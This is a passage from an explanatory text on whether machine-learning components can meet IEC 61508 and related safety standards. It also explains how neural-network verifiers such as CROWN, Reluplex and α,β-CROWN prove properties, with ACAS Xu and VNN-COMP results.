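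*The Use of Formal Methods*, a later chapter that develops the same proposals, gives the example of a summer intern who uses a theorem prover to show that a design meets its requirements. The company could then claim to have used formal methods, even though the intern may have misread the requirements, the engineers may have changed the design since, and nobody has checked the code against the design. The chapter instead proposes demonstrating that the design fulfils the requirements, that the source code fulfils the design, that the compiled program fulfils the source code, and that run-time errors cause no dangerous failure.

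The first link in the chain is a set of requirements that is consistent and "relatively complete", meaning that it rules out every dangerous behaviour that can be described in its own terms. Checking for this might have exposed the gap behind the Qantas accident. The requirements for the angle-of-attack filter already covered readings and times, so they could describe two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and the engineers would have had to decide how the filter should handle them.

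IEC adopted much of this approach in August 2024, in the technical specification IEC TS 61508-3-2. Its central concept is the assurance point, which consists of two products of the development process and a provable property that relates them. For the braking function, the products might be the written requirement and the C code, and the property would be that the code meets the requirement for every permitted input. IEC concedes in the introduction that the methods recommended in the 2010 standard do not rule out run-time failures, and says that current techniques can exclude many types.

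The 2010 standard does rank evidence by rigour, in an annex that is only informative. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, reproduces the scale:

- R1 has few or no objective criteria for acceptance, as in field trials or tests chosen by judgement.
- R2 has objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised.
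- R3 rests on systematic reasoning that the property holds, and formal proof is one of the examples.

The annex suggests at least R1 for SIL 1 and SIL 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest rigour available for SIL 4. A developer could argue that no rigorous technique is available for learned components, and so satisfy the wording with weak evidence, even for a SIL 4 function.

### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

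*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from about 2018 by the chipmaker Analog Devices, summarises the guidance in IEC 61508-3. Artificial intelligence is "not recommended" above SIL 1, and at SIL 1 the standard makes no recommendation for or against it. As with any "not recommended" technique, a developer could still use it at SIL 3 with a written justification, but would have to convince an assessor.

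The entry is narrower than this summary suggests. Its full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which does not refer to networks that read camera images. It appears in the table on software architecture, beside techniques such as retrying a failed operation, and was apparently meant to cover a program that diagnoses and corrects faults in a running system. According to another part of the standard, such programs can efficiently support supervision in diverse channels, which do the same job by different methods.

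If the entry doesn't apply to such a network, the network is ordinary software and has to satisfy all the other rows in the tables, many of which do not fit it. The 2019 review of neural-network control software took the entry to apply, and concluded that IEC 61508 was not applicable to such systems because the standard does not recommend artificial intelligence. On either reading, a developer has no clear route to a high integrity level under the 2010 edition.

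Railway engineers have mostly kept learned components away from safety functions. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the industry does not currently use AI for functions that require high integrity levels, and compares the 80 to 99 per cent accuracy typical of AI models with the hazard rates for SIL 3 and SIL 4. The comparison is crude, because accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, while a hazard rate is the number of dangerous events per hour. A camera system that classifies 10 images per second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, of which 360 are wrong at 99 per cent accuracy. Most of these errors may be harmless, since the next image corrects them. But SIL 4 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours, so almost every error would have to be harmless.

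A draft amendment to EN 50716 was published for comment in 2026. EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), the Estonian listing of the draft, says it addresses misunderstandings about machine learning without changing the fundamental requirements, partly because standardization in this area is still limited. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* says the added guidance concerns support tools and functions that are not safety-critical.

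### Why trained weights cannot be traced to requirements

Certification of conventional software depends on traceability. Engineers number each requirement, record which parts of the design and which lines of code implement it, and link it to the tests that check it. For example, the limit on braking commands might be requirement 112, implemented by one comparison in the code and checked by four tests. An assessor can trace requirements to code to see whether the programmers forgot anything, or trace code back to requirements to see whether the program contains anything that nobody asked for. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the rule that every function must be traceable to a documented requirement as the foundation of aviation software certification.

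In a trained network, no line of code corresponds to "detect pedestrians". The program that runs the network consists of general instructions for multiplying and adding, which would be the same if the network recognised tumours. The behaviour depends on the weights. A slight change to one weight might shift the scores for pedestrians, lorries and shadows together, so an assessor could not trace that weight back to any requirement. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

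Forward traceability fails even earlier, at the requirement. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), whose full text appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives the example of a safety goal to detect every pedestrian on the road. To trace this goal, engineers would have to break it down into cases, and it isn't clear how they could define them all. They might leave out a person in a wheelchair, for example. The problem is less severe in some industrial settings, where existing standards for protective sensors on machines define person detection by measurable conditions, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can trace such a requirement whatever the underlying technology, because it concerns physical measurements, not what a person looks like.

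Code coverage is also less informative for neural networks. At high integrity levels, developers commonly have to show that their tests executed every statement in the program. This is useful for ordinary code because each statement handles a particular case. But processing a single photograph can execute every multiplication in a network, so one test might cover all the code and reveal almost nothing about how the network would handle the next photograph.

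Engineers have proposed tracing requirements to data instead. For a pedestrian detector, they would list kinds of pedestrian, lighting and distance, and show that the training and test sets contain enough examples of each. An assessor could then notice if the data lacked wheelchair users, for example. But this tracing does not show what the network learned from the examples, and it does not protect against cases missing from the list itself. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that formal methods would have to cover the origin and history of the data before they could properly address how learned models behave.

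### How newer documents respond

TR 5469 is the broadest attempt to connect machine learning with IEC 61508. As a technical report it informs engineers and contains no binding requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI technology at all and that some explicitly forbid it, and then classifies components according to how far those standards can cover them:

- Class I components can follow existing standards in full. The C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic are an example.
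- Class II components can follow them only in part, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- For Class III components, no adequate set of methods was known when ISO and IEC published the report.

Deep learning models are more likely to fall in Class II or III, but the classification also depends on use. If a network is isolated so that it cannot affect the safety function, ordinary standards apply whatever its class.

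An annex goes through the tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row. Many techniques carry over, including error-detecting codes and analysis of the effects of a change. Coding rules and strongly typed languages work for the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the models. According to the annex, some level of formal verification is possible, but it is "hardly possible for the whole AI system" because of the size of the executable code. Even a verifier of unlimited speed would also need a specification of what a pedestrian looks like. The row on artificial intelligence has no settled interpretation, because IEC is reviewing it for a future edition.

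ISO and IEC have been turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, which, unlike the report, can contain requirements. For road vehicles, ISO published PAS 8800 in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers insufficiencies, to components that use AI. Compliance is voluntary unless a carmaker or regulator requires it.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is entirely about formal methods for neural networks. It describes how to select and apply these methods to prove robustness properties. One such property is stability, which means that the network's answer stays the same throughout a specified region around an input. Because the standard is a methodology, it does not specify how large the region must be for a SIL 3 function or whether stability is the right property to prove.

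Aviation regulators have chosen to extend the existing system to software that learns from data. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are examining how established principles apply to such software, and expects manufacturers to start with narrow applications that they can verify thoroughly. EASA's 2024 concept paper gives guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, but does not cover systems that act without human oversight. It calls for "learning assurance", a counterpart to software assurance that includes managing data and training. In November 2025 the agency followed it with a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, which is not binding until EASA adopts it. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for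 machine learning, meant to play roughly the role that DO-178C plays for conventional software. It is known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems have been postponed. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but does not prescribe formal verification. Cars, trains and aircraft are largely outside its direct duties because the EU intends to write equivalent requirements into the separate laws for those sectors.

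### Extending the standards or excluding the networks

Engineers and researchers from the car, rail and aviation industries discussed whether a system that relies on machine learning can reach a high safety integrity level (SIL) at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany, in April 2024. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) records arguments for and against, without attributing them to individuals.

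The argument for excluding learned components is that they lack a fault model. Engineers know how hardware wears out and how programs go wrong, so they know what to test and control. The seminar found no theory of learned models good enough to guide engineers in the same way. Its summary of this session concludes that learned components should for now perform only functions whose failure people are willing to accept, and that engineers should use these applications to gain experience.

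Ladkin's criticism of IEC 61508 weakens one part of this case. If nobody has shown that the recommended methods produce software with the failure rate required for a given SIL, then conventional software at SIL 4 also depends partly on trust in a process. Conventional software is still in a stronger position, because engineers can prove that it meets a specification they wrote and understand, as they did for line 14.

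Those who want to extend the standards reply that integrity belongs to the safety function as a whole, so a low-integrity network might be part of a SIL 3 function if something else catches its errors. The seminar considered a design with two different sensors, a separate detector for each, a component that combines their results, and a checker that compares the combined result with the sensor data. One study of railway obstacle detection combines several channels with statistical evidence to try to reach SIL 3. Standards for runtime assurance allow a simpler, trusted component to take over from an unproved one.

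This works best when a conventional component can judge whether the network's output is safe. A few lines of code can reject a steering command that would take a vehicle off a mapped track. But if the network's task is to notice a child on the track, a conventional checker would also have to detect the child, and people usually train a network because nobody could write such a program. A second network may miss the same child because it may have learned from similar data, much as two sensors froze together on the A320 near Perpignan. The case for excluding networks at the highest levels seems stronger here, at least until somebody can show that the channels fail independently.

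Participants at Dagstuhl thought formal methods were mainly useful for the components around a network, such as monitors and wrappers that restrict its output. They thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible, which seems reasonable for networks that read images but too sweeping for small networks with a few numerical inputs. For example, a network that receives only a distance and a closing speed could be required to command at least 6 m/s² of braking whenever the distance is below 20 m and the closing speed is above 10 m/s. A proof of that requirement would cover every input in that range and would not require explaining what each weight does.

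## How is a property of a neural network proved?

The requirement on distance, closing speed and braking is a case of bounded behaviour. With N for the network, the property to prove is

N(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

A verifier searches for a violation, an input x in the input set X whose output N(x) lies outside the safe set Y. For the braking network, a violation is a distance and closing speed in the stated range at which it brakes too gently. If the verifier finds such an input, anyone can check it by running the network once. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. Many tools print "SAT" when some input satisfies the conditions for a violation and "UNSAT" when none does, so "UNSAT" means the property holds.

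Reading a neural network's weights is rarely enough to prove a property of the network. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compare two networks with three hidden neurons each. The weights of the first are all 1, 0 or −1, and a line of algebra shows that it computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it seems to approximate the same function, but nobody could tell from the weights how large its error can be.

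An even smaller network is enough to compare the methods. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y ≤ 3.5, or the stricter property that y ≤ 2.5. Both are true because y never exceeds 2, but the methods differ in which they can prove.

### Propagating bounds through the network

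Interval arithmetic is the method that requires the least computation. The sum x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, so h1 lies between 0 and 2. The same bounds hold for h2, so y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but doesn't prove either property.

It is loose because interval arithmetic treats h1 and h2 as unrelated. In fact h1 reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then h2 is 0. Linear bounds keep track of this connection. Between −2 and 2, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so

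ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2

Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The result proves y ≤ 3.5 but not y ≤ 2.5.

CROWN, an algorithm published in 2018, does the same for deep networks. It starts from the output and replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with a straight line above or below it, depending on the sign of the neuron's weight. It then writes the inputs of those neurons in terms of the layer before, and repeats the two steps until only the network's own inputs remain. The result is a linear expression, whose maximum over a box is easy to find because each input is at one end of its range there. CROWN needs no approximation for a neuron whose sum has the same sign across the input set, because its ReLU either always passes the sum on or always returns 0.

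Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so the slope α can be chosen freely in that range. Using the same α for both neurons gives y ≥ 2αx1, which can be as low as −2α. The lower bound on y is therefore −2 for α = 1, −1 for α = ½ and 0 for α = 0, and 0 is the true minimum. In a deep network, no single rule gives the best slope for every neuron. According to the tool descriptions collected in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), an improved version called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, the kind of step-by-step optimisation also used to train networks. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so stopping the optimisation early makes the bound less precise but still sound.

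Better slopes can't prove the stricter property. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both sums are 1, and any line that stays above the ReLU from −2 to 2 has a height of at least 1.5 there, so the upper bound on y is at least 3. Bound propagation by itself is incomplete, which means that it never reaches a verdict on some true properties, however long it runs.

### Branch and bound

The remaining error comes from neurons that are active for some inputs and inactive for others. Treating the two cases separately removes it.

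If x1 + x2 is negative, h1 is 0. The linear bound on h2 then gives y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 ≤ 2, which is good enough, so this case is closed. If x1 + x2 is zero or more, h1 equals x1 + x2, and the bound becomes y ≤ 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, which can reach 3. This case needs another split:

- If x1 − x2 is also zero or more, y = 2x1, which is at most 2.
- If x1 − x2 is negative, h2 is 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is again at most 2.

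So y never exceeds 2, and the input (1, 0) reaches that value, so 2 is the true maximum. This proves y ≤ 2.5.

The procedure is called branch and bound because it alternates between splitting a case and bounding the parts, dropping any part whose bound proves the property. Two neurons have four combinations of active and inactive, but the proof needed only three cases. The saving matters far more with 300 neurons, which have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because in the worst case it splits on every neuron, and the network is then linear within each part, so an exact answer is easy to compute.

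Each split also adds a condition that can tighten the bounds. When both sums are zero or more, y = 2x1, and the box alone allows values down to −2. But the two conditions together imply that x1 can't be negative. β-CROWN makes use of this by subtracting a multiple β of each sum, which can only lower the expression because neither sum is negative:

y ≥ 2x1 − β(x1 + x2) − β(x1 − x2) = 2x1(1 − β)

With β = 1, this gives y ≥ 0. The verifier α,β-CROWN optimises both kinds of number and runs on a graphics processor, which can work on many cases at once. Tools built this way did best in the 2026 competition.

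A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the neurons. If it cuts the range of x2 into slices of width w and uses plain interval arithmetic on each, it gets the bound y ≤ 2 + w. Two slices (w = 1) give y ≤ 3, which is enough to prove y ≤ 3.5. Four slices (w = 0.5) prove y ≤ 2.5, but no number of slices proves y ≤ 2. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. Cutting each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, but doing the same to a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which consists of 3,072 numbers, would give 10³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, can split the inputs of small networks and splits on neurons in larger ones.

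### Constraint solvers

A tool can write the network and the violation as a list of constraints instead of computing bounds, then use a solver to check whether any input meets them all. Some of these tools use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines true-or-false reasoning with arithmetic. General SMT solvers can treat each ReLU as an either-or condition, but may then have to check an enormous number of combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities.

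Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for the sum before the ReLU and one for the result after it. It lets the two disagree for a while and repairs them step by step. Take the false property y ≤ 1.5. In simplified form, the search for a violation might run like this:

1. Set y to 1.6, and set h1 to 1.6 to match.
2. h1 should equal ReLU(x1 + x2), but both inputs are still 0. Set x1 to 1 and x2 to 0.6.
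3. Now x1 − x2 is 0.4, but h2 is still 0. Set h2 to 0.4, which makes y equal to 2.

All the constraints now hold, so (1, 0.6) is a counterexample, and the search found it without splitting any cases. For the true property y ≤ 2.5, the repairs can't succeed. Once Reluplex has repaired the same neuron five times, it splits on that neuron. If both neurons are active, for instance, y = 2x1 exceeds 2.5 only when x1 is above 1.25, which is outside its range. When the solver reaches such a contradiction, it identifies the split that caused it. If that was the fifth of eight nested splits, the solver undoes the last three at once.

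Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple questions about networks of 300 neurons, with a limit of four hours each. Of the four SMT solvers, two answered none and two answered two each, while Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds for each. Its successor Marabou, published in 2019, also handles other functions made of straight pieces. A newer tool, NeuralSAT, records which combinations of active and inactive neurons led to a contradiction, so that it doesn't try them again.

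Gurobi solves mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron whose sum z lies between −2 and 2, a variable a that must be 0 or 1 is enough:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1. The largest possible h is then (z + 2)/2, the same line as before, so the first bound on y is again 3. The solver then branches on the values of a until it reaches the true maximum, so the method is complete.

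The constant 2 in these constraints is the limit on z. An engineer who doesn't know the limit might write 1,000 to be safe, and the first bound on y would then be 1,001. Katz and colleagues used a very large constant in their test of Gurobi, which may partly explain why it timed out on the other five questions. α,β-CROWN sometimes uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, but first computes tight limits for every neuron.

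### Reachable sets

Another group of tools computes a set that contains every possible output and checks whether it overlaps the forbidden region. The sets need a shape that makes each layer's effect on them easy to compute.

A zonotope describes each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. In the example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. The ReLU of a sum z between −2 and 2 lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1, so the tool writes it as z/2 + ½ + e/2, with a new variable e for the uncertainty. Adding the two neurons gives

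y = 1 + e1 + e3/2 + e4/2

which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper end proves y ≤ 3.5. The lower end is clearly too low, because a sum of two ReLUs can't be negative.

A star set allows linear inequalities between the variables, so it can include conditions such as h ≥ 0. With one star, the range of y narrows to [0, 3]. An exact version splits a star in two wherever a neuron can change sign. In the example, it produces four stars, one for each triangle formed by the diagonals of the input square. The resulting range of y is [0, 2].

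| Method | Range found for y | Proves y ≤ 3.5 | Proves y ≤ 2.5 | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0 to 4 | no | no | no |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | yes | no | no |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | 0 to 3 | yes | no | no |
| One approximate star | 0 to 3 | yes | no | no |
| Branch and bound on neurons, exact stars, SMT, mixed-integer programming | 0 to 2 | yes | yes | yes |

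An SMT solver returns yes or no rather than a range, but repeated queries would narrow down the same range. Calling a method "complete" assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited time. When an approximate set overlaps the forbidden region, the overlap may be a false alarm, as in abstract interpretation.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Complete methods can take exponentially long, and this is probably unavoidable. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and one that did so for neural network verification could be used to solve all the others quickly too.

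The proof shows that a ReLU network can imitate a logic formula. Take three statements a, b and c, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and this formula:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

Finding values that make such a formula true, when it has many variables and many brackets of three, is a classic NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. Each bracket becomes one neuron:

v1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

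v2 = 1 − ReLU(1 − ((1 − a) + (1 − b) + c))

If at least one term in a bracket is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the bracket's value is 1. If all three terms are 0, the value is 0. For a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, v1 and v2 are both 1 and the formula is true. For a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, v2 is 0 and the formula is false. Suppose a verifier tries to prove that v1 + v2 is always below 2. Any violation it finds makes the formula true, and a proof that no violation exists means that the formula can never be true.

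The inputs of a network can take any value from 0 to 1, so the construction also has to exclude the values in between. The gadget Katz and colleagues give for this seems to contain a small error, since it also accepts 0.5. An easy fix is for the specification to require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be at most 0 for each input, because this expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive everywhere between.

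Developers now test verifiers on such networks because they know in advance whether the formula each one encodes can be true. The result concerns the worst case, though, and networks that engineers train for real tasks can be much easier to verify.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near, is a standard test case for neural network verification. Its developers originally stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified avionics. As an experiment, they trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

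Each network has five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The system chooses the network using two more quantities: the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically, rounded to one of nine values. That makes 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", a weak left turn, a weak right turn, a strong left turn and a strong right turn. Weak turns are 1.5° per second and strong turns are 3° per second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

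Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. One is that if the intruder is nearly straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the advice must not be "clear of conflict". This property applies when the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the direction is within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead, the headings are almost opposite, and the speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. Another is that the network never advises a strong turn if the vertical separation is large. The table gives six of the ten, with the total time Reluplex needed in 2017.

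| Property | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
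| Intruder far away: always "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 network | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timed out on 1 network | no result |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | counterexample for 1 network | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row was a real error. The network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to reproduce, as simulations had also suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain it. Another property, not listed above, requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the specification was wrong and they left the networks unchanged.

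The search was far smaller than the worst case allows, because splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons was often enough to determine the state of all the others. Proof time still rose steeply with the size of the input set. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, the stability property that ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes, for changes of up to δ in each input. For one input point, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 but about four hours with δ = 0.1.

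Later tools are much faster. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports an additional property that Reluplex had not finished checking after 48 hours. ReluVal, which bounds outputs with symbolic intervals, took 289 seconds, and its successor Neurify took 23. The organisers of the 2026 competition posed 186 questions, applying the first four properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, answered every question, including the one about strong turns on which Reluplex had timed out. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

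PyRAT took one to three seconds per network to check what appears to be the property in the table's first row. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the 41 networks it finished, so checking has become several thousand times faster. Some of the speedup comes from the modern graphics processor in the machine that ran the 2026 tools, but the 2018 results suggest that much of it comes from better algorithms.

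For the same networks, the choice of set affects both what can be proved and how long the computation takes. *NNV* (2020) reports that, for the property about an approaching intruder, zonotopes could prove 2 of the 45 networks safe and approximate stars could prove 29. Exact sets avoid the loss of precision but can take much longer to compute. For the property that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score, *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) reports that the exact computation on one network took 4.4 hours and produced 193,197 separate sets, while the approximate one took 22 minutes and produced a single set. On some other networks, the exact computation had not finished after 48 hours.

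### Why this case suits proof

ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input set into small boxes. More importantly, each input is a physical quantity with a unit. "An intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet ahead" translates into limits on the inputs, and an aviation expert can judge whether the limits and the required advice make sense. A table also defines the intended answers. An image classifier has none of these advantages, for the same reason that engineers can't fully specify a pedestrian detector.

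The properties are modest, however. In the approaching case, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second unless they are at different heights. A strong turn changes the heading by less than 3° in that time. The proof shows that the network doesn't give absurd advice at that moment. Showing that the aircraft avoid each other would require a proof about the controller and the aircraft's motion together.

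The proof also assumes that the five numbers are accurate, so the input set has to allow for sensor errors. If the reported distance can be wrong by up to 200 feet, an engineer who wants to cover true distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet has to prove the property for reported distances from 1,300 to 2,000 feet, and widen the limits on direction, heading and speed in the same way. The new proof may take longer, or the verifier may find a counterexample in the wider set.

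## How large a network can be verified, and can the proof be trusted?

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 neurons each, whereas a network that reads camera images has thousands or millions of inputs. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition gives the best public evidence of how close verifiers have come to handling such networks. It has taken place every year since 2020, and the organisers run all the tools themselves on cloud machines of equal cost.

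Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues received thirteen tools from eleven teams, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits within one benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

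α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it answered 3,164 questions, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This total says little about cameras, because 1,080 of the questions concern small networks that classify sentences and have only 30 inputs. Many questions were also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline, answered 1,551 of them with a quick search for counterexamples followed by bound propagation without any branching.

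The benchmarks with image networks are more informative. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results. Each input value is the brightness of one pixel in one of three colours.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Questions | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced YOLO | – | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
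| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

All six benchmarks test local robustness to slight changes in the brightness values of a given image. The percentages are shares of the questions selected by the people who proposed the benchmarks, not of all images. For TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers, they left out images that a simple method could already verify.

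YOLO is a family of networks that find and label several objects in an image at once. The benchmark uses a simplified version with a much smaller core and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The network outputs 845 candidate boxes, and the property requires it to detect the original object with enough confidence in at least one of them. The property doesn't limit false detections, so a network could satisfy it and still detect a lorry that isn't there, which is the error behind phantom braking.

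The traffic-sign networks mostly use weights of +1 or −1, which suits small, cheap processors. The best one classifies 96 per cent of German test signs correctly. The test cases cover three images per network and five sizes of change, from 1 to 15, apparently on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. α,β-CROWN found a change that altered the network's answer in 36 of 45 cases, taking less than six seconds in all but two of them. No proof is possible in those 36 cases, so most of the missing proofs are due to the networks and not the tool.

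### Why the number of parameters misleads

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 VGG-16 properties in about 9 to 26 seconds each, but it gave no answer within 100 seconds on 77 of the 200 transformer questions.

One reason is the number of inputs that vary. The VGG-16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. Each neuron in the first layer reads a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one pixel away from the border affects only 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. The remaining three VGG-16 properties took α,β-CROWN more than 1,000 seconds each on the same network, presumably because more of the image could change.

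Larger input changes also make a network harder to verify. Suppose a neuron takes 27 numbers (nine pixels in three colours) with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If each number can change by up to 1/255, one step on the brightness scale, the neuron's sum can move by at most 27 × 0.1 / 255, or about 0.011. If the sum is 0.05 for the original image, it stays positive and the ReLU passes it on unchanged. With changes of up to 8/255, the sum can move by about 0.085, so it could be positive or negative. The neuron is then undecided, and the verifier has to approximate it or split it into two cases.

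The number of undecided neurons largely determines the difficulty of a proof. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University make use of this in Relusplitter, a program that generates hard test questions. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided neurons. For example, if a neuron's sum z always lies between 1 and 3, its ReLU returns z. But z also equals

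2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

so two undecided neurons can take the place of one that was no trouble at all. The rewritten network gives the same answers and is harder to verify.

The networks in one benchmark have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs each. α,β-CROWN solved all 32 verification problems and took about eight seconds for the largest networks.

Transformers pose a further difficulty because they multiply computed quantities by each other as well as by fixed weights. If two quantities can each take any value between −1 and 1, any linear lower bound on their product is at most −1 when both are 0, although the product itself is 0. Errors of this size add up quickly.

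Perception networks in use take larger inputs. The original YOLOv2 usually takes images of 416 by 416 pixels, 64 times as many pixels as the benchmark's version. Some recent driver-assistance cameras deliver around 8 million pixels, about 3,000 times as many as the benchmark's version takes, although the network may work on a smaller copy. Such systems often combine several cameras and successive images. The competition's separate extended track included a network from Collins Aerospace with 1.2 million input values. All six questions about it had counterexamples, so the benchmark doesn't show whether anyone could prove a property of a network that large.

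### One proof covers the surroundings of one image

A proof of local robustness covers a very small part of what a camera can see. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each value can change by up to two steps on the 0-to-255 scale, it has up to five possible settings, so the proof covers as many as 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, images. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of this size, and nearly all the images the proof covers look identical to a person.

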